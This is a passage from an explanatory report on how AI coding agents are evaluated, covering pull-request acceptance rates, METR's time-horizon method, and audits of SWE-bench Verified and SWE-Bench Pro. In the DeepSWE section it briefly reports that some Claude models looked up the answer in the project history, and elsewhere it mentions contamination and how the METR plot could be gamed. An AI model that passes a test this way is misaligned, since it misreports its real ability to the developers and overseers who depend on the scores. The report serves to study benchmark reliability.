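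Reviewers of human pull requests did much the same. In the repositories where Farrag could compare the two, the odds rose by a factor of 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for humans. Some other statistical models showed a slightly steeper rise for agents. A simpler explanation is that large projects contain more code for a reviewer to mention, whoever wrote the change.

This is evidence against one version of the claim that large repositories are a special problem for agents, but Farrag didn't measure whether maintainers accept less agent work in large repositories. The program also found only an estimated 59% of the references on agents' pull requests and 39% of those on humans'.

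### Does acceptance measure success?

Agents are probably relatively good at documentation, unless reviewers are less careful only when an agent wrote it. Maintainers may check all documentation less carefully because mistakes in it rarely crash anything. But if that fully explained why they accept more of it from agents, human documentation should also have an unusually high acceptance rate. In Li and colleagues' first study, the rate was 76.5% for human documentation and 76.8% for all human work.

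*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers projects that merge some pull requests without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' work on tests went without review, compared with 41% for refactoring and 25% for bug fixes. For human work, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. The high acceptance rate for tests in Rahman and colleagues' data may therefore be partly due to a lack of review. The overall share of agents' work without review had fallen from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026.

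Agents also had help from reviewers on some merged pull requests. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests, and in 15.4% of them a reviewer had either changed the code or given feedback that the agent then acted on. Reviewers helped in this way with 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. The acceptance rate counts pull requests that had this help as full successes, although they took more of a maintainer's time.

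What happens after the merge is a better test of quality, but there is still little evidence about it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by humans, and traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. Agents' changes were less likely to have introduced a bug, but the difference was very small, and it was statistically significant in only one of the four stages. The method also identifies fixes by words such as "fix" in later commits, and can't detect bugs that nobody has found yet. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a separate study, which found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs.

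Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, much as they chose which tasks to submit to METR's trial, and AIDev doesn't include the tasks they kept for themselves. This selection can make agents look worse as well as better. If developers mostly hand over tedious bugs that nobody else wants, maintainers may close working fixes as unimportant. AIDev also can't separate the quality of the code from what a maintainer thinks of whoever wrote it, because that would require maintainers to judge changes without knowing who wrote them.

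The acceptance rates are also old. AIDev covers agents from the first seven months of 2025, and even Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data end in November of that year. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while features made up a growing share of its work. Current agents' rates could be very different. The order of the task types may last longer, since a performance improvement will still be harder to verify than a documentation fix, but nobody has repeated the full comparison with the agents of late 2026.

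## METR's time horizon: sorting tasks by how long they take a person

METR sorts tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, regardless of their purpose. This puts a documentation fix and a database migration on the same scale. It also separates quick bug fixes from week-long ones, which a single success rate for bug fixes combines.

METR then describes each agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on a task that would take a person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself, although people often read it that way. A thousand one-hour maths problems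 don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

### How METR measures it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. In one that takes three seconds, the person picks out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The method has four steps:

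1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people took one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Where there is no usable time, a researcher estimates one.
2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
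3. For each agent, a statistical model fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

- *p* is the agent's chance of success on the task.
- *t* is the task's length in human time.
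- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and *p* is 50%. For a task four times as long as the horizon, the difference is −log 4, and with a slope of 1 the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. For a task sixteen times as long, it is 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6%. Here are the chances of success for an invented agent with a two-hour horizon, at two different slopes.

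| Length of task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 16% |

Both versions of the agent have the same headline time horizon, but the first fails one in five half-hour tasks, while the second fails almost one in three. A developer who wants an 80% chance of success can give the first agent tasks of up to 30 minutes, but the second only tasks of up to 12 minutes.

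Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

### The estimates

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes |
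| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |

METR changed its tasks and analysis over time, so small differences in this table mean little. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or a little over four months.

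*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

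### Too few long tasks

The 12-hour estimate is so uncertain mainly because Time Horizon 1.1 contains few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. Of its 228 tasks, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, and none takes more than 30 hours. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks on both sides of it. If an agent solves many of the longest tasks, the curve may cross 50% beyond the longest one, which is why the interval can extend to 66 hours.

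The original data had a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it included only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. A company that happened to train its model on similar tasks could noticeably raise the model's time horizon without making it better in general.

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested how much the estimates depend on choices in the analysis. The results for Opus 4.6 and other recent models were:

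| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

Because METR fits a logistic curve, a model's time horizon can fall when the model does better on short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a very easy task. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Having many tasks above 12 hours would correct this, but there are too few.

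Almost all of the effect of the public tasks comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation. But these few problems account for nearly five of the 12 hours, and those hours are probably irrelevant to a developer who never does that kind of work.

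The human times are also rough. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

All four changes lower the estimate, but at least one other reasonable change raises it. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and in the original study people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and got horizons 28–47% higher. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

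There is good evidence that agents have rapidly become able to do longer tasks of this kind. There is much weaker evidence for any particular model's horizon, which is the number a developer needs when choosing which tasks to give an agent.

### Equally long tasks can differ greatly

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on average half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, but METR says its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

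Trying again therefore helps a user less than the average suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But if the agent can't do a third of the tasks, the figure can't exceed about 67%, however many attempts the user makes. The time horizon doesn't show which third a new task belongs to.

For short tasks, human time may barely indicate difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Instead of assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, they estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore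 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who sorts small jobs into five-minute and 25-minute ones learns very little about which of them an agent can do.

Nguyen and Fithian also note that 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks. According to Cotra, such guesses are more common among the long tasks, where accurate times matter most for measuring new models.

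### Whose two hours?

The people METR timed were skilled, but they were new to each task and its code. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues from METR's own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

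If this ratio holds elsewhere, a task that METR would list as two hours might take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. If she gives an agent with a two-hour horizon a job that would take her two hours, that job may be 10 to 36 hours long on METR's scale. With a slope of 1, the agent's chance of success would be about 5–17%. The experiment covered only a few issues at one organisation, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but it makes sense that maintainers would be faster than METR's listed times. This also fits METR's first randomised trial, in which AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

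METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas developers often have to ask colleagues what they want and share a system that changes while they work on it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Performance improved at a similar rate on the tidier and messier halves, which is some reason to expect progress on messy work. However, all of these tasks were tidy enough for a program to score, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

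Time horizons also depend on the field. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR measured other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of hours in one field might have a horizon of only minutes in another.

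### Predicting success from the code

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) takes a more direct approach and looks for features of the task that make agents fail. It covers 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, most of them in Python. A single agent, the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had attempted each task about five times on average. An attempt counted as a success if the final code passed all the repository's tests.

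As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, most results were all or nothing. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and the other 17.7% on some.

Al-Haque and Johnson described each task by 54 features in three groups:

- 13 features of the patch (the correct change to the code), such as the number of lines deleted and of separate places edited
- 14 features of the repository, such as its size and number of folders
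- 27 features of the prompt, such as its length and how many pronouns it has per sentence

They trained a model on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, and tested it on the other 20%. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen solved task higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

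| Features the model used | AUC | Known before the work starts? |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.863 | Partly |
| Patch only | 0.846 | No |
| Repository only | 0.839 | Yes |
| Prompt only | 0.599 | Yes |
| Repository and prompt | 0.839 | Yes |

The three strongest predictors of failure were many deleted lines, many separate blocks of edits, and long stretches of unchanged code between those blocks. The fourth was a large number of top-level folders in the repository. The task with the highest predicted chance of success, 99.7%, needed a compact edit in two places. The task with the lowest, 1.3%, needed only a moderately large change, but its repository had many top-level folders.

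The wording of the prompt mattered little overall, but it mattered more on tasks with a middling chance of success. For 70% of those tasks, at least one prompt feature was among the five most influential features, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. The prompt features measure grammar, such as how many nouns a pronoun could refer to. They don't measure whether the writer left out something the agent needed to know. A grammatical request to "fix the search" would score well on most of them, so the result doesn't show that developers can write careless instructions.

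### A category must be recognisable in advance

Task categories help a developer decide what to give an agent only if she can tell which category a task belongs to before anyone has done it. She usually can when tasks are sorted by purpose, since she knows whether she is asking for documentation or a bug fix, but acceptance rates vary a lot within each type.

People can estimate only roughly how long a task will take a person. For some of METR's tasks, researchers had estimated the length before anyone was timed, and METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With a slope of 1, if a task is four times as long as a developer expected, a predicted 50% chance of success is really 20%.

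The patch features fail the test because Al-Haque and Johnson took them from the finished fix. They describe their method as a way to estimate difficulty in advance, which is true for someone building a benchmark, who already has the solutions, but not for a developer with a new bug report.

Repository features, such as the number of folders, are easy to measure and give an AUC of 0.839 on their own. However, Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, not by repository, and there are about 29 tasks per repository. The same repositories will therefore often appear in both the training and the test data, so the model may partly have learned which repositories are easy, and its accuracy could be lower on one it has never seen.

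The second problem is that a repository's size is practically the same for every task in it. The number of folders may help a company with 50 repositories decide where to introduce agents first, but it doesn't help a developer who works on one project all year choose which of this week's ten issues to delegate. The other features known in advance are those of the prompt, which predict only slightly better than guessing.

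She can still guess what the patch will look like. Someone who knows the code can often tell from a bug report whether the fix will be in one function or in six files. Other research suggests that this guess is useful. *RepoRescue* (2026) tested agents on repositories that newer software had broken and found that size explained only part of the difficulty. Agents had more trouble when a change in one file had to stay consistent with changes in others.

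A developer who correctly guessed that a task needed only a small patch could still wrongly expect an agent to solve it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes 12 tasks that needed only a simple change but that no agent solved. In ten of them, the agents located the bug but wrote a plausible fix in the wrong layer of the program, which treated a symptom and left the cause. In the search box example, an agent might add a check to the search page when the fault is in a routine that other pages also use.

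Al-Haque and Johnson didn't test developers' guesses, but a team could easily do so. Before each task, the developer writes down how many files she expects the change to touch and how long she would need by hand. After a few dozen tasks, she can check which estimate better predicted whether she kept the agent's work. She should include some tasks she expects the agent to fail, because otherwise she may not learn whether her estimates differ between the tasks it fails and the ones it completes.

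## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: two standard benchmarks and their audits

Al-Haque and Johnson counted an attempt as a success if the agent's code passed the repository's tests. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that AI companies often quote when they launch new models, also use tests to judge attempts. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but in 2026 it withdrew its support for both because it found that many of their tests reject correct solutions.

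### From a GitHub issue to an exam question

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. One task, from the website-building toolkit Django, was to stop the login code from searching the database when it has received no username. The fix added two lines that end the login attempt at once if the username or password is missing.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests, both those that failed before the fix and those that already passed, but it doesn't have to resemble the original fix (the gold patch). A program can collect these tasks from a project's history, so a benchmark can have thousands of them without anyone writing them by hand.

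### How OpenAI chose the 500

Some of these tasks were nearly impossible, such as the scikit-learn task whose hidden test required the exact wording of a warning. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 random tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the description was too vague to be fair, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single developer could exclude a task.

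The reviewers flagged the descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total, which it admits was probably too many. It then made a set of 500 from the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the long tasks as possible and choosing the others at random.

GPT-4o's best score doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the tasks OpenAI discarded were unfair and that the increase didn't come only from removing hard ones.

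Verified covers only a small part of programming. Its tasks come from the same 12 Python projects, and reviewers estimated that 196 of them would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, counted 161 tasks in Verified that need a change of only one or two lines. So even if every test were fair, a high score would mainly show that an agent can make small fixes in well-known Python projects.

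### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. To find out whether the models had almost stopped improving or something was wrong with the remaining tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. The task counts below are calculated from its percentages.

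| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on a detail of the solution that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for something that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. Pylint comes with a program that draws diagrams of code, and a user complained that the diagrams left out type hints (notes about what kind of value a variable holds). The developer who fixed this happened to name a new function "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, the tests fail with an import error before they check any diagrams.

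A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. A SymPy function solves equations of the form xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), which means finding an *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. In the issue, a user reports that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*, for example when *a* is 17 × 17 and *p* is 17. An agent can fix this and still fail, because the original pull request resolved three issues and its tests check all three, but the agent has read only one.

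The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those o3 had trouble with. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%. If all of them were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. A top score of 80.9% is so close to that limit that the slow progress is weak evidence of whether the models were still improving.

The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. If a test accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed that task nearly every time, and the reviewers would never have looked at it.

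### Answers from memory

OpenAI was also suspicious because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it solved the task by recalling that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

This is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. To see how common it was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task in Verified. GPT-5 then questioned other models over 15 rounds, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information those models revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

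All three of the models it questioned had memorised at least some of the material:

- GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of the Django login issue and reproduced the two-line fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number, and returned details of the issue along with the corrected rule for valid usernames.

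OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. A model can also memorize a solution without being trained on the benchmark itself. The login fix became part of Django, so a model trained on later versions of Django has the answer in its training data. Knowledge of Django's code is useful to someone who works on Django, but it won't help with a company's private code.

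Contamination matters more when the tests are unfair. A skilled engineer who has never seen Pylint's code will probably choose a different function name and fail, while a model that has memorized "get_annotation" can pass even if it's worse at programming. OpenAI says it found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it for this reason.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks were ready. The same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

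### What SWE-Bench Pro changed

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Most published scores are for the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 repositories and use Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. Another 858 are secret, and 276 come from the private code of 18 startups.

To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. But the code is public, so companies can still download it.

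SWE-Bench Pro also excludes trivial edits. Its average solution changes 107 lines across four files, and no repository contributes more than about 100 tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro deals with narrow tests by telling the agent what the tests check for. For each task, people wrote a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. For example, one task is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, a catalogue of books. The requirements specify the function to create, the file to put it in and the web address to call.

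This made a huge difference to the scores.

| | With requirements and names | Issue description only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the tests would otherwise reject many valid solutions. That's probably true, but a list of functions and files also tells the agent how to design the solution, which is often a large part of the work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark from 2026, uses the same Google Books task as an example of overly detailed instructions. They run to about 6,000 characters and mention some 39 names from the code. Developers seldom write such detailed instructions when they delegate a feature.

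Pro's scores also depend heavily on the agent's step and spending limits. GPT-5 scored 25.9% when Deng and colleagues stopped it after 50 steps or $2 per task, and 41.8% at the same reasoning setting without those limits.

This affects a statistic in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which says that the best models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which was obtained under the tight limits and at a lower reasoning setting. If the later models had no such limits, a fairer starting point is about 42%. The gain is then about a third smaller, though still fast.

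### Three audits of Pro

The day after OpenAI made its recommendation, a user of an online AI forum objected to it. The user had reviewed 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with the help of a Claude model, and argued that Pro was much worse than Verified.

Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people join a discussion site with an invitation but no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one would pass. The user thought Pro's builders had collected any change that added or edited a test, even when the developers had only adjusted an old test to fit new code.

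Another task has incorrect tests. They apply a rule called "is not one of" to the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. Since 3 isn't in the list, the answer should be "true", but the tests require "false", so an agent that gets the rule right fails the task. The project's code had the same mistake at the time, and its developers fixed it later.

Another forum user later reported on an audit of the whole set, and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

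In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex investigated each task, ran its tests and looked at why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

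Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found tests that checked too little and task descriptions that were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because the other 445 tasks got only the automatic check. Lenient tests were especially easy to miss. The engineers and the agents looked at the same 286 tasks, but the engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%.

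The 80.3% score is also hard to reconcile with the audit. Subtracting the 9.4% of tasks with lenient tests from the engineers' 34.1% leaves 24.7% that should wrongly fail good solutions. If those tasks were all impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, or 76.7% with the agents' figures. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details, remembered them or found the solution somewhere, or the reviewers may have called some solvable tasks broken.

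OpenAI has a stake in how Pro is judged. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that OpenAI published the audit in the same week as its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Its products had also scored poorly on Pro. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro when a ranking firm tested it, and between 64 and 84 on other benchmarks. However, the forum user had reported the same kinds of flaws in February, when OpenAI was still recommending Pro.

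Scale AI does not appear to have publicly answered OpenAI or the forum users. The notes that accompany the *SWE-Bench Pro* code mention one repair, from February 2026, when Scale AI removed some tests that were out of date or had been included by mistake. One type of test had required the year to be 2025. In October, Scale Labs' page still presented Pro as a rigorous benchmark and didn't mention the audits.

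### DeepSWE and the wrong verdicts

OpenAI counted broken tasks, but a task with a bad test can still give the right verdict on a particular attempt. Datacurve, a startup, checked the verdicts themselves when it released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve picked 30 random tasks from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each attempt had solved the problem, and Datacurve compared those judgements with the test results.

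| | Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accepted a wrong solution | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests rejected a correct solution | 24% | 1.1% |

If the judge was right, about a third of Pro's verdicts were therefore wrong. A hypothetical 1,000 attempts, 500 of which pass the tests, illustrate how these error rates affect a score.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really solved | 415 | 240 | 655 |
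| Not solved | 85 | 260 | 345 |

The published score would be 50%, and the true score 65.5%. The published score is off by only 15.5 points, even though 32.5% of the verdicts are wrong, because the two types of error partly cancel out. If both types were equally common, the score would be exactly right, but a developer would still learn very little from it about which tasks the agent had solved.

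The errors may also differ between agents. If two agents both score 50%, readers can't tell whether one lost points for unusual but correct solutions while the other gained points from lenient tests. Pro's files also included the project's full history, which contained the solution, and some Claude models looked it up.

Datacurve has an interest in these results. It builds training data for coding models, according to the AI Engineer conference programme. An audit in which its own benchmark makes almost no mistakes is good publicity. Datacurve also wrote the tests for DeepSWE and ran the judge, which was a language model. VentureBeat notes that others still need to reproduce the findings, although Datacurve has published its tasks and records so that they can. Scale has interests too, since it sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

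OpenAI's audit supports the claim that Pro's tests are often wrong, but it doesn't confirm the figure of a third. The two percentages measure different things and are similar only by coincidence.

To avoid these problems, DeepSWE doesn't use old pull requests. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are new, the solutions have never been part of the projects, and people wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. The average solution adds 668 lines, more than five times as many as in Pro, but the instructions are less than half as long as Pro's.

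Models' scores also spread out much more on DeepSWE than on Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that Pro's easier and possibly contaminated tasks had inflated its Pro score, but DeepSWE's tasks are also much bigger, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to contamination.

A single instruction can affect how an agent works. SWE-Bench Pro includes an instruction not to change any tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in 28% and 18% of attempts on Pro, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE, which has no such instruction. An agent might therefore work more carefully for a developer than it did on Pro.

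### Why old pull requests make poor exams

OpenAI traces most of the flaws in Pro to the issues and pull requests its tasks came from. A user who reports a bug doesn't need to describe it completely, because a maintainer will ask for whatever is missing. By the time someone writes the fix, much of the specification is in the comments or in the developers' heads.

Developers usually write the tests last, when they already know the solution. A developer who has just written "get_annotation" can import it in a test, since the test only has to show that this code works and keeps working. It doesn't have to accept a different solution to the same problem. Developers also combine several fixes in one pull request for convenience, as they did in SymPy. These are good practices, and they cause trouble only when someone removes the developers' discussion and uses what is left to test others.

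Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much one of these flaws affects failure rates. Ding wrote a program to find names, file locations and exact messages that a test depends on but the description leaves out, and applied it to 98 graded tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark. In 25 of them, at least one test needed a name or location that an agent couldn't have inferred. Parts of the code with such a hidden dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

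Those parts might have been harder for other reasons, so Ding also ran an experiment that changed only one hidden name in the correct solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

When Ding removed the affected tests, the ranking of the agents stayed much the same, but their scores within individual projects changed. The stable ranking is reassuring for a buyer who only wants to know which agent is best, though it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed.

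Ding also looked at four other benchmarks. In those whose task descriptions came from release notes or summaries by a language model, a third or more of the tasks had hidden dependencies. Almost no tasks did in the benchmarks where people had screened the tasks for this problem or written them to match their tests.

### What the benchmarks say about kinds of task

We can learn little from Verified and Pro about which tasks agents do well. Verified sorts its tasks by estimated time, but only 45 are estimated to take more than an hour, so each one changes the score for that group by more than two percentage points. Pro includes bug fixes, new features, optimisation, security and user interfaces. Deng and colleagues give the number of tasks of each type, but discuss the results by programming language, repository and size.

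Agents did best on changes to a single file, and their success rate fell sharply as the number of files grew. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved more than 10% of the tasks that involved ten or more files, but there were only about 20 to 30 such tasks. In some repositories every model solved less than 10% of the tasks, while in others the best model solved more than half. This variation agrees with Al-Haque and Johnson's finding that features of the repository predict success.

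The models scored lower on the startups' private code than on the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones. Scale Labs concludes that private code gives a more realistic measure. The models may have memorized some of the public code, but the startups' tasks may also be harder.

Broken tests make comparisons between categories less reliable because they don't affect all categories equally. A bug fix often changes existing code, so the tests can call functions whose names the agent can see. A new feature usually needs new functions, and the agent has to guess the names the tests use. Deng and colleagues mention that agents' solutions vary most for feature additions, where the tests are likely to reject good solutions. If a benchmark with such tests showed that agents were worse at features than at bug fixes, part of the difference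 could come from having to guess names.

### What people use in late 2026

Both benchmarks are still in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but continues to publish results for 484 of its 500 tasks. In August, a month after OpenAI's retraction, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) introduced a new AI model and reported its Pro score. Because the model's developers had altered Pro's files so that agents couldn't read the solution in the project's history, the score isn't strictly comparable with older ones.

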